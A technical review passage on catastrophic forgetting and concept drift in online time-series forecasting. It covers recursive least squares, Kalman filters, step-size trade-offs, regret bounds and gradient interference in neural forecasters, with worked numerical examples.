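# Catastrophic forgetting in online time-series forecasting, and FSNet and other methods of adapting to drift

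## Forecasting a stream whose rules change

In online time-series forecasting, a model predicts future values of a series and keeps learning as new observations arrive. This suits series whose behaviour shifts after the model has gone into use, such as electricity load and road traffic. However, a neural network that trains on the newest data can lose much of what it learned from older data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This is a problem because older conditions sometimes return.

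Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, fitted a statistical model of French national electricity demand to the years 2014 to 2017, using temperature and the calendar, and measured how far later demand differed from its predictions. The two largest breaks came in March 2020, with the first COVID-19 lockdown, and on 10 October 2022, when a period of energy saving began. From then until 1 March 2023, demand averaged 10.6% below the model's prediction.

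RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, reports in *Consumption remained stable in 2025 at a lower level than pre-crisis* that electricity consumption partly recovered in 2021, after the pandemic, but had no comparable recovery after the energy crisis. Corrected for weather and calendar effects, RTE puts consumption at 6.8% below its 2014–2019 average in 2023 and still about 6% below in 2025. A forecaster that had kept its pre-pandemic coefficients could still make some use of them in 2021, but they would have overstated demand in 2023 and after.

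Adaptation clearly improved forecasts during the energy-saving period. In the day-ahead benchmark by Doumèche and colleagues, repeating the previous day's load gave a root-mean-square error of 4.0 gigawatts, and a fixed statistical model gave 2.3. A Kalman filter, which updates the model's coefficients as observations come in, reduced the error to 1.4. But demand that winter followed a new pattern, so the benchmark doesn't test whether remembering an old one helps.

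### The online loop

Let $s_t$ be the observation at step $t$, a vector of $C$ variables. In the notation of Hong, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting*, the model's input is the look-back window, the last $L$ observations, and its target is the next $H$ observations:

$$x_t=(s_{t-L+1},\dots,s_t),\qquad y_t=(s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+H}).$$

The number $H$ is the horizon. With hourly data and $H=24$, the model forecasts the whole next day at once.

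In the online loop, the model predicts $\hat y_t$ from $x_t$, the true values arrive, the error is added to the score, and the model updates its weights before the next prediction. When $H$ exceeds 1, all the true values are available only $H$ steps later. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, call this procedure test-then-train or prequential evaluation. The model is tested on each observation before training on it, so the stream needs no separate test set.

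The more usual procedure in machine learning is to train once on the early part of a series and test on the last part. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the forecasting network FSNet, argues that this is often too optimistic. Its plots of cumulative error on several standard datasets show sharp peaks mostly in the first 40% of the data and a fairly calm stretch afterwards. The objection is sound in principle, but curves of this kind exaggerate the calm because an error of a given size moves a running average less as the stream grows longer, which makes late drift harder to see than early drift.

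A model trained once can be run through the online loop without the update step. This frozen model is a necessary baseline because comparing against it shows whether the updates helped.

### What changes, and how fast

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that generates the data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by its start time $d_s$ and end time $d_e$. Inputs $X$ and targets $y$ at time $t$ follow a joint distribution $p_t(X,y)$, and a drift has occurred if $p_{d_s}(X,y)\neq p_{d_e}(X,y)$. The width of the drift is $w=d_e-d_s$.

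A change in $p(X)$ alone is virtual drift, and a change in $p(y\mid X)$, the relation between inputs and targets, is real drift. Virtual drift occurs, for example, when a record cold spell brings temperatures outside the range of a load model's past data, but households heat their homes as before. In the winter of 2022–2023, the French used less electricity at a given temperature, which is real drift for any model that predicts demand from weather and the calendar. Virtual drift can also cause errors, since a model may have fitted the relation badly, or not at all, where its past data were thin. But the old and new knowledge are compatible, and a good model keeps both. After real drift they contradict each other, and Cossu and colleagues accept that forgetting may then be desirable.

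In forecasting, the two kinds of drift rarely stay separate for long, because today's targets become part of tomorrow's look-back window. The distinction also depends on which inputs the model has. When Doumèche and colleagues added an index of how many people were at work, derived from mobile-phone data, the Kalman filter's error fell further, from 1.4 to 1.2 gigawatts. Part of the apparent change in the rules was a change in a variable the model had lacked.

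Drifts also differ in speed. In an abrupt drift, which has zero width, one regime (a stretch with a stable relation between past and future) gives way to another in a single step. A gradual drift takes longer, such as the five-week transition in the French data between 5 September and 10 October 2022. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes gradual drift in the narrow sense, during which an old and a new data-generating process coexist, from incremental drift, in which the parameters of one process change smoothly. Pham and colleagues group the two as "gradual, incremental shifts", and this wider sense is convenient for forecasting.

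Recurring drift is the return of an earlier regime. Hong and colleagues give the example of road traffic, where the change from Friday to Saturday resembles the same change a week earlier more than it does the change from Thursday to Friday. They contrast it with "emergent" drift, such as the effect of a new public transport line, for which no earlier pattern exists.

Whether a weekly cycle counts as drift depends on the model. A look-back window of 60 hourly values covers two and a half days, so it contains only weekdays on both Thursday evening and Friday evening. A model without calendar variables then has little information to indicate that a weekend is about to start. With a longer window or a day-of-week input, one fixed function can cover the whole cycle. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about capacity, using electricity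 prices that follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large network that receives the season as an input learns both patterns and can then stop learning, while a network too small to hold both does better if it relearns each pattern when its season returns.

### A coefficient that never stops moving

The word "regime" suggests a stream cut into pieces. Pham and colleagues build on that picture: they treat a series as a sequence of stationary segments, each a separate learning task, and withhold the change points from the model. Learning under that condition is called task-free. Some streams have no change points to withhold. The simplest is a linear forecaster's world with a moving coefficient,

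$$y_t=\varphi_t x_t+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If $x_t$ is the latest observation and $y_t$ the next one, this is a first-order autoregression whose coefficient changes over time.

Suppose $\varphi_t$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 8,000 steps, increasing by 0.0001 at each step. The rule barely changes between neighbouring steps but differs greatly between the two ends of the stream. No step marks the end of one task and the start of another, so an analyst who divides the stream into regimes has to choose the boundaries arbitrarily.

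A forecaster that uses the estimate $\hat\varphi$ has an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2+(\varphi_t-\hat\varphi)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2].$$

A forecaster frozen at 0.1 has a penalty of $0.16\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2]$ when the coefficient has reached 0.5, and four times as much at 0.9. A forecaster that tracks the coefficient with a lag of 100 steps is off by only 0.01, so its penalty is $0.0001\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2]$. The tracker retains nothing of the value 0.1. This does no harm while the coefficient rises, and very little if the coefficient later falls back at the same pace, because the tracker follows it down with the same small lag. Memory helps more when an old relation returns suddenly.

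*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) applied a model of this form to the French lockdown of 2020. It kept the nonlinear effects $f$ of the model's inputs fixed and updated only a vector of multipliers $\theta_t$, so that $\mathbb{E}[y_t]=\theta_t^\top f(x_t)$. With so few parameters to update, the model could react quickly when the lockdown changed electricity demand.

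Without task boundaries, a forecasting system also needs a rule for when to update its model. According to *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026), needless updates waste computation and can increase forgetting, while late updates leave the model poorly matched to the current data. The paper's method updates the model only when recent errors give persistent evidence of drift.

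### Forgetting and its cost

Plasticity is a model's ability to learn a new regime quickly, and stability is its ability to keep what it learned before. Urettini, Atzeni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Continual Learning for Time Series* that a forecaster on a stream needs both, even though it doesn't know when the regime changes. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe failure of stability in which training on later regimes makes the model perform much worse on earlier ones.

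Where a stream does divide into $N$ known tasks, researchers can measure this loss directly. *Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting* (2025) writes $P_{i,j}$ for the root-mean-square error on task $j$ of a model trained up to task $i$, and defines average forgetting as

$$\mathrm{AF}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left(P_{N,j}-P_{j,j}\right).$$

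The companion measure of plasticity is the average of $P_{j,j}$, the error on each task immediately after training on it. Lower values are better for both plasticity and average forgetting. However, average forgetting is calculated by retesting the model on old test sets, and a live stream may never return to the old tasks.

Discussions of forgetting often conflate three things. The first is change in the weights. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that a learner's parameters or beliefs can change without any loss of earlier information, so the distance the weights have moved is a poor measure of forgetting. The second is worse performance on an old regime, which average forgetting measures. The third is the extra error that accumulates while a model relearns a regime it has already met. Only the third raises error on the live stream, and it does so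 only when an old regime returns.

Retained performance and speed of relearning can rank methods differently. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, trained small networks on two image-recognition tasks in alternation and compared four rules for updating the weights. On handwritten digits, RMSProp preserved by far the most accuracy on the first task after training on the second, while plain gradient descent gave the largest speedup over initial learning when the first task returned. On pictures of clothing, accuracy on the first task fell below 0.001 under all four rules, yet the rules still differed in how fast the network relearned it. These were classification tasks with clean boundaries, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to forecasting, but the distinction between the two measures does.

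Suppose that the moving coefficient $\varphi$ jumps from 0.9 back to an earlier value of 0.1, that $x_t^2$ averages 1, and that each update closes about 1% of the remaining gap between the model's estimate and the new value. Ignoring noise in the updates, the excess squared error sums to roughly $0.8^2/(2\times0.01)=32$. If the old regime then lasts 1,000 steps, relearning adds about 0.03 to the average squared error per step. If it lasts only 100 steps, relearning adds about 0.28, which is considerable against a noise variance of 1. Faster learning reduces this added error, but it grows when old regimes return often and briefly. A stored memory of the old regime could avoid most of it, provided that the model recognises the regime soon after it returns.

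*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* concludes that remembering is valuable only insofar as it helps at future steps, and that an agent can forget recurring information and still do well if it relearns quickly. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea with a theorem that splits a learner's long-run average error into two terms, forgetting and "implasticity". Forgetting is information about the future that the learner's previous state contained but that neither its new state nor the newest observation contains. Implasticity is information about the future in the newest observation that the learner fails to absorb. Losing facts about the past that have no bearing on the future therefore does not count as forgetting. The theorem measures error as a divergence between probability distributions,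 so the split does not transfer directly to the squared errors that forecasting papers report.

Some designers accept forgetting. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts cloud computing workloads, aims for accuracy on the current, evolving task and makes no attempt to protect earlier ones. This is reasonable if old workloads seldom return, or if the model can relearn them with little training.

### Scoring the stream

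The usual scores average the errors of all $T$ forecasts that a model issues along the stream. For $C$ variables and horizon $H$, the cumulative mean squared error and mean absolute error are

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{THC}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t-\hat y_t\rVert_2^2,\qquad
\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{THC}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t-\hat y_t\rVert_1 .$$

Squaring gives large misses more weight, so a few bad steps after an abrupt drift can dominate the MSE while the MAE hardly moves.

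Neither number means much unless it is compared with the same number for a simple forecast. The persistence forecast repeats the last observation, $\hat s_{t+h}=s_t$. The seasonal-naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, $\hat s_{t+h}=s_{t+h-m}$ for a season of $m$ steps and $h\le m$. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) shows why these baselines matter with the example of a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus noise. Persistence is the best possible forecast for such a series, so a complex model that beats it has been lucky. Persistence is also hard to beat under drift, because it adjusts to a shift in level after a single observation and has no learned parameters for new data to overwrite.

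The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) builds the comparison into the score. For a single series with $N$ observations before the online phase, it is

$$\mathrm{MASE}=\frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{\frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{N}\lvert s_i-s_{i-m}\rvert}.$$

The denominator is the average error of the naive forecast on those early data, where $m=1$ gives one-step-ahead persistence. A value below 1 means that the model's average error on the stream is smaller than the denominator. If the series becomes more volatile later, the early denominator is out of date, so running the naive forecasts on the same stream as well is safer.

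Slow adaptation and forgetting both add error in the steps after a change, so cumulative error does not separate them. A model that never learned a regime well can finish with the same score as one that learned it and forgot it before it returned.

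## Tracking drifting parameters before deep networks

Engineers and statisticians tracked changing coefficients long before anyone trained a neural forecaster online. Adaptive filters came from signal processing, and models with time-varying parameters came from econometrics. Research in online learning added guarantees that need few assumptions about the noise. Many of these methods deliberately discard old data, because an estimate that gives old observations full weight stays close to the old parameter values after real drift.

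An ordinary average adapts slowly to drift once it includes many observations. After 10,000 observations, a new one moves the average only about a ten-thousandth of the way toward the new value. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020) conclude in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* that the ability to forget is "crucial to the ability to learn".

### Recursive least squares

Recursive least squares (RLS) fits a linear model to the data so far and revises the fit after each observation, without storing the old ones. For the moving coefficient of the previous section, $y_t=\varphi_t x_t+\varepsilon_t$, it chooses the estimate $\hat\varphi_t$ that minimizes

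$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-i}\,(y_i-\hat\varphi_t x_i)^2,$$

plus a term for the starting guess, which fades if $\lambda<1$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the forgetting factor. An observation that is $k$ steps old has weight $\lambda^k$.

Between steps the algorithm keeps only the estimate and a number $P$, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. One step runs as follows:

1. Predict $\hat y_t=\hat\varphi_{t-1}x_t$.
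2. Observe $y_t$ and compute the error $e_t=y_t-\hat y_t$.
3. Compute the gain $K_t=P_{t-1}x_t/(\lambda+x_t^2P_{t-1})$.
4. Correct the estimate: $\hat\varphi_t=\hat\varphi_{t-1}+K_te_t$.
5. Update the uncertainty: $P_t=(1-K_tx_t)P_{t-1}/\lambda$.

With several inputs, the estimate becomes a vector and $P$ a matrix, but the steps are the same.

The weights add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$, so the memory is about 100 steps for $\lambda=0.99$ and 1,000 for $\lambda=0.999$. The cut-off is gradual, since an observation that old still has about 37% of the weight of a new one. MathWorks' *Recursive Algorithms for Online Parameter Estimation* gives 0.98 to 0.995 as the typical range, a memory of 50 to 200 steps. Goel and colleagues give 0.99 to 0.9999, or 100 to 10,000 steps, and add that results are often extremely sensitive to the choice, which users make by trial and error.

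With $\lambda=1$, old data keep their full weight. Goel and colleagues prove that $P$ then shrinks to zero if the inputs keep varying enough, and the gain shrinks to zero with it. With $\lambda<1$, the gain stays above zero. If $x_t$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, $P$ settles at $1-\lambda$, so for $\lambda=0.99$ each update closes 1% of the gap, as in the relearning example of the previous section.

Forgetting can also discard old information when no new information replaces it. Suppose an hourly load model with $\lambda=0.999$ has a coefficient for heating, whose input is zero all summer. After six months, the last winter observations weigh about 1.2% as much as new ones, although no new evidence about heating has arrived. For that coefficient, step 5 has only divided $P$ by $\lambda$ each hour, making it about 80 times larger. Noise in the first few cold hours of autumn can then throw the estimate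 far off. Engineers call this covariance wind-up. Variable-direction forgetting, the remedy Goel and colleagues describe, discounts old data only in the directions of the input space where new data bring information.

### Kalman filters and score-driven models

A Kalman filter replaces the fading weights with an explicit model of how the coefficient moves. In the simplest version the coefficient follows a random walk,

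$$\varphi_t=\varphi_{t-1}+v_t,$$

where the steps $v_t$ have mean zero and variance $q$. The recursion is almost that of RLS. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ takes the place of $\lambda$ in the gain, and the last step adds $q$ to the uncertainty where RLS divides by $\lambda$:

$$P_t=(1-K_tx_t)P_{t-1}+q.$$

With $q=0$ and $\sigma^2=1$ this is RLS without forgetting, as MathWorks notes.

The ratio $q/\sigma^2$ sets how fast the filter adapts. With $x_t=\pm1$ again, $\sigma^2=1$ and $q=0.0001$, the coefficient typically moves by 0.01 per step and the gain settles near 0.01, which gives the same speed as RLS with $\lambda=0.99$. The advantage of the Kalman filter is that each coefficient can have its own $q$, so the filter can follow a volatile coefficient closely while barely moving a steady one. But it models each coefficient as a random walk, which has no tendency to return to earlier values.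 If a coefficient once spent 5,000 steps at 0.1 and is now at 0.9, the filter treats a return to 0.1 as no more likely than a move to 1.7.

Score-driven models, from econometrics, move a parameter along the score, the gradient of the log-likelihood of the newest observation. With one lag, the form that Urettini and colleagues give is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\omega+A\,s_t+B\,\theta_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the score after rescaling. If the noise is Gaussian and $\theta$ is the coefficient $\varphi$, the score is proportional to $x_te_t$, so with $\omega=0$ and $B=1$ the rule takes a gradient step on the squared error. With $B$ between 0 and 1, the parameter drifts back towards $\omega/(1-B)$ when the errors give it no push. This is a memory of a sort, but of a single long-run level.

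Assuming a different noise distribution changes the response to large errors. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and unit scale, the update from an error $e$ is proportional to $5e/(4+e^2)$, so an error of 10 moves the parameter less than an error of 2. This protects the estimate from a faulty meter reading, but it slows adaptation just after an abrupt drift, when large errors are evidence that the regime has changed. Urettini and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks in their method NatSR.

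### Lag against noise

The simplest tracker is a learner with one weight and a fixed step size $\eta$:

$$\hat\varphi_t=\hat\varphi_{t-1}+\eta\,x_te_t.$$

This is the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule from signal processing, which is stochastic gradient descent on the squared error, up to a factor in the step size. Suppose the inputs and noise both have variance 1 and the coefficient rises by $\delta$ at every step.

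On average, each update closes a share $\eta$ of the gap between estimate and coefficient, while the coefficient opens the gap by another $\delta$. The two balance when the gap is $\delta/\eta$, which is the lag. Each update also lets in some noise, with variance $\eta^2$, and the pull towards the true value removes a share of about $2\eta$ of the accumulated variance per step. That variance therefore settles at about $\eta/2$. The expected squared error in excess of the unavoidable noise is

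$$\text{excess error}\approx\frac{\delta^2}{\eta^2}+\frac{\eta}{2}.$$

For $\delta=0.0005$, the best step size is 0.01. The estimate then lags by 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the mean squared error, and the noise adds 0.005, for a total of 0.0075. In general, the best step size is $(4\delta^2)^{1/3}$, so when the drift is eight times as fast, the best step size is four times as large.

| Drift per step | Excess error, η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | Best η |
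|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | as small as possible |
| 0.0001 | 0.0105 | 0.0051 | 0.05 | 0.0034 |
| 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.0075 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.002 | 4.0 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

No step size in the table works well at every speed. A step size of 0.001 works very well when the coefficient is constant but very poorly when it moves by 0.002 per step. A step size of 0.1 can track the coefficient at every speed in the table, but its estimates are always noisy. The second row is the slow drift from the previous section, from 0.1 to 0.9 over 8,000 steps. The calculation there included only the lag, which is 0.0001 at this step size, but the noise adds fifty times as much.

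The effect of drift depends on whether it keeps the same direction, as well as on its speed. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed, 2020) derives bounds for LMS in which the drift penalty grows as $1/\eta^2$ when the coefficient keeps moving the same way, but only as $1/\eta$ when its changes have mean zero. In the one-weight example, random changes with a standard deviation of $\delta = 0.0005$ give a drift term of $\delta^2/(2\eta)$. The best step size is then 0.0005, a twentieth of the value for steady drift, because most of the changes cancel out and are not worth tracking.

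For abrupt drift, suppose the coefficient jumps by $J$ every $N$ steps. Relearning adds about $J^2/(2\eta N)$ per step, the noise again adds $\eta/2$, and the best step size is $J/\sqrt N$. For jumps of 0.8 every 1,000 steps, the best step size and the resulting excess error are both about 0.025. For jumps of 0.8 every 100 steps, both are 0.08. Relearning alone added 0.28 in the previous section, partly because the step size of 0.01 was too small.

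Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves an upper bound of this kind for a wide class of linear trackers, with one term each for the starting error, the noise and the lag. When the observation noise is correlated over time, the noise term grows and the best step size shrinks. Khodadadian also proves a lower bound for a model with one coefficient and Gaussian noise. Over a specified range of drift speeds, no estimator, even one that uses future observations, can improve on a well-tuned constant step size by more than a constant factor. For independent noise, the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of 8,192, so the bounds establish how the error scales with drift speed but only loosely constrain its size.

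### Online ARIMA and the best fixed coefficients

A well-tuned step size requires knowledge of the drift. Online learning takes a different approach and compares the learner with a rival after the fact. If $\ell_t(w)$ is the loss at step $t$ with weights $w$, and the learner used weights $w_t$, its static regret is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w_t)-\min_{u}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u).$$

The rival $u$ is the best single set of weights, chosen with the whole stream in view.

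In *Online Learning for Time Series Prediction* (2013), Anava, Hazan and colleagues applied this approach to the autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model, which predicts a value from the last $k$ observations and the last $q$ noise terms. The forecaster can't observe the noise terms, so it can't compute the model's prediction even with the right coefficients. Anava and colleagues assumed that the influence of old noise decays geometrically, which let them replace the noise terms with $m$ additional past observations. The result is a linear model of the last $m+k$ values, which the learner can update at every step.

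They proved that with gradient steps the regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. With squared loss and a second-order rule called online Newton step, it grows as $k\log T+q\log^2T$. In both cases the regret per step goes to zero, so in the long run the learner does about as well as the best fixed ARMA model. These results don't require the noise to be Gaussian or identically distributed.

In *Online ARIMA Algorithms for Time Series Prediction* (2016), Liu, Hoi and colleagues extended the method to series with trends. Their forecaster takes differences between successive values, once or several times, predicts the next difference and adds the earlier values back. The benchmark is now the best fixed ARIMA model, in which the "I" stands for "integrated" and refers to the differencing.

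Such a guarantee is only as good as the best fixed model. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) gives a simple example in which the target is −1 for the first half of the stream and +1 for the second. The best constant prediction is 0, with a squared error of 1 at every step. A learner that predicts the running average of past targets is nearly perfect in the first half and very poor in the second. Its average squared error over the whole stream is also about 1, so its static regret is close to zero. A persistence forecast is wrong only at the start and at the switch, so its average squared error over 1,000 steps is about 0.005.

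Both ARIMA papers tested moving coefficients. In one simulation by Anava and colleagues, the coefficients shifted gradually over 10,000 steps, and in another they switched abruptly halfway through. The Newton version did best under the gradual drift, although Anava and colleagues describe it as less adaptive than gradient descent. Its steps shrink roughly as $1/t$, so on a much longer stream with the same drift it would fall further behind the changing coefficients. Liu and colleagues ran similar simulations. Neither paper simulated a return to earlier coefficients, so the simulations could not show whether remembering them would have helped.

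### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret lets the rival move. It compares the learner with a sequence $u_1,\dots,u_T$:

$$R_T(u_1,\dots,u_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u_t).$$

No learner can match a comparator that changes arbitrarily at every step, so the guarantees depend on how far the comparator moves in total. The usual measure is the path length, $P_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert$, where $u_t$ is the comparator at step $t$.

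In *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) proved that for convex losses with bounded gradients and weights, no algorithm can guarantee a dynamic regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $P_T$ is the path length. Gradient descent with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ has the weaker guarantee $\sqrt T(1+P_T)$. If a coefficient switches between 0.1 and 0.9 100 times over 10,000 steps, the path length is 80 and the two bounds are 900 and 8,100, up to constant factors.

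Gradient descent reaches the lower figure only if its step size suits the path length, which nobody knows in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore run several copies at once, each with twice the step size of the one before, and average their outputs, giving more weight to the copies with the lowest losses so far. Eight copies are enough for 10,000 steps.

A forgetting factor can serve the same purpose in linear regression. Jacobsen and Cutkosky proved that discounted least squares reaches the best possible dynamic regret with the right discount, and that an algorithm can learn the discount as it runs. However, forgetting increases regret when nothing changes. *Trading-Off Static and Dynamic Regret in Online Least-Squares and Beyond* (2019) analyses a family of forgetting factors that can be set without knowing the path length $V$. Static regret is at most of order $T^{1-\beta}$, and dynamic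 regret is at most of order $\max(T^{1-\beta}, T^{\beta}V)$. A larger $\beta$ therefore tightens the static bound but loosens the dynamic bound when the stream changes a lot.

Path length also misses differences that matter to a forecaster. A coefficient that goes from 0.1 to 0.9 has a path length of 0.8 whether it jumps or takes 8,000 equal steps. Khodadadian's bound uses the sum of squared changes, which is 0.64 for the jump and 0.00008 for the slow rise. Under both measures, going back to 0.1 for the fiftieth time adds as much as moving the same distance to a value the coefficient has never had.

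### What a tracker cannot bring back

A forgetting factor steadily reduces the weight of every old sample. *Selective Memory Recursive Least Squares* (2022) calls this "passive knowledge forgetting" and argues that it stops a model from accumulating knowledge. Running several trackers side by side does not solve this if they differ only in speed. The gradient learners of Zhang and colleagues have this limitation, and so does the RLS-Bank, a forecast corrector that combines six forgetting factors, from *Training on the Future* by Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026). The slow trackers hold a blend of past regimes and the fast ones hold the latest, but none holds an earlier regime separately.

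A switching model keeps regimes separate by storing each one's coefficients and the probability that it applies now. A bank of models can do so by giving each regime its own forecaster. Suppose a switching model has stored the coefficients of two regimes, 0.1 and 0.9, exactly, $x_t$ is $\pm1$, and the noise has variance 1. After a switch, each observation shifts the log-odds towards the correct regime by 0.32 on average. If the model initially gives that regime a probability of 1%, it needs about 14 steps to reach even odds, and the excess squared error totals roughly 9 over the whole change.

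When regimes last 1,000 steps, the best constant step size has a total excess error of about 25 per regime, and memory removes more than half of it. However, that reduction is only 0.016 per step, compared with a noise variance of 1. When regimes last 100 steps, the best tracker's total excess error is about 8, and memory removes almost none of it.

A single coefficient is the easiest case to relearn, though. With 100 coefficients and a jump of the same overall size, updating all of them adds noise, which requires a smaller step size. For regimes lasting 1,000 time steps, the best tracker's excess error rises about tenfold, to roughly 0.25 per time step. Recognising a stored regime takes no longer than it did with one coefficient.

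## Why neural forecasters forget earlier regimes, and the first remedies

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a standard neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9). Once the network answered all of them correctly, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2 and kept testing it on the first set. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five training trials. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero.

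The new sums did not contradict the old ones. Both sets included 1+2 and 2+1, and the network got worse even at those. In a second experiment, the network had to give one of two answers to the same stimulus, depending on an extra signal in the input. It learned both sets of answers when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them in training, but lost the first set when they trained on one after the other. The network was therefore large enough for both sets, and its input contained enough information to choose between them, so the order of training caused the forgetting.

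### Opposing gradients

A network uses the same weights for many different inputs. French points out that these shared weights help it generalize but also mean that new training can overwrite what it learned earlier.

Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss on regime A, and suppose an update moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta u$. For a small step, *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the change in the loss on A as

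$$\mathcal L_A(\theta-\eta u)-\mathcal L_A(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_A^\top u.$$

Plain gradient descent on regime B uses $u=g_B$. The loss on A then falls if $g_A^\top g_B$ is positive and rises if it is negative. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the first case transfer and the second interference.

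For a forecaster with a single output $f(x)$, squared loss and errors $e=y-f(x)$, the product for two samples $i$ and $j$ is

$$4\,e_ie_j\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top\nabla f(x_j).$$

Interference is strong when the two forecasts depend on the weights in similar ways, as they usually do for similar inputs, and their errors have opposite signs. For example, a load model's forecast for a cold evening may be too low one winter and too high the next.

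*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied how much two tasks conflicted in trainable resistor networks. When the tasks were identical, their gradients pointed in the same direction and training on the second task caused no forgetting. When the second task required opposite outputs for the same inputs, the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions and forgetting was greatest. The paper treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic because the gradients change as the weights change.

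The optimiser also affects forgetting. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) measures interference using the step the optimiser actually takes, which can include momentum from earlier steps and a separate scaling for each weight. After an abrupt drift, some of that momentum still comes from the old regime.

### Why a stream makes it worse

Offline training passes over the data many times and shuffles it, so a batch usually contains samples from several regimes and their opposing gradients partly cancel. An online forecaster usually trains on each new sample once, in order. Pham and colleagues note that deep networks converge slowly under these conditions and need many more samples after a drift.

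Single samples give noisy gradients. In the previous section's one-weight learner, the inputs are $\pm1$ and the Gaussian noise has variance 1. If the learner's estimate is 0.5 too low, a single sample moves it in the wrong direction about 31% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for an average over 32 independent samples.

Consecutive samples are far from independent, though. With a look-back window of 60 steps, neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 values, and with a horizon of 24 steps, their targets share 23 of 24. Their gradients tend to point in similar directions, so a long stretch of one regime can move the weights a long way without samples from other regimes to counteract it.

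### When the window reveals the regime

As with the weekly cycle in the first section, one network can fit several regimes if its look-back window shows which one applies. For a first-order autoregression, it could estimate the coefficient from the window and multiply the latest observation by it. A nonlinear network can at least approximate this calculation, but a linear forecaster can't, because it multiplies the latest observation by the same number in every regime.

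If windows from two regimes look the same but require different forecasts, the best single forecast under squared loss is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each regime. More training won't remove the error this causes.

Between these extremes, the window gives partial information. An estimate of a first-order autoregressive coefficient $\varphi$ from $L$ observations has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(1-\varphi^2)/L}$. For $L=60$, this is 0.13 when $\varphi=0.1$ and 0.10 when $\varphi=0.6$. A forecaster that assigns each window to the nearer coefficient confuses 0.1 with 0.6 in fewer than one window in fifty, but confuses 0.4 with 0.6 in almost one in five. To separate the second pair as well as the first, it would need a window about six times as long. These figures assume that the whole window comes from one regime, but for the first 60 steps after an abrupt drift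 it contains observations from both the old regime and the new one.

Forgetting is avoidable when the window is informative, but sequential training can still cause it, as McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment showed. It is less clear how often this happens in forecasting. Du (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay*, trained small networks on sequences of five phases. When the phases were different pairs of handwritten digits, accuracy on a phase fell by an average of 35 percentage points between the end of training on that phase and the end of the sequence.

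Du also trained a network to predict the next hour's electricity load from the previous 96 hours. The phases were either five successive periods or five groups of customers, and forgetting was negligible in both cases. In many phases the final error was slightly lower than the initial one. A likely reason is that the network can infer a customer's usual level and daily cycle from 96 hours of data, which is most of what it needs for a one-hour forecast. Du used mini-batches and a fixed number of passes over each phase, so the result may not hold for a forecaster that learns from one sample at a time.

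### What relearning costs

Suppose that the coefficient alternates abruptly between 0.1 and 0.6, and that a one-weight learner with a step size of 0.01 follows it. If $x_t^2$ averages 1, each update closes about 1% of the gap. Ignoring gradient noise, the excess squared error after a switch adds up to

$$0.5^2\,(1+0.99^2+0.99^4+\dots)=\frac{0.25}{1-0.99^2}\approx12.6.$$

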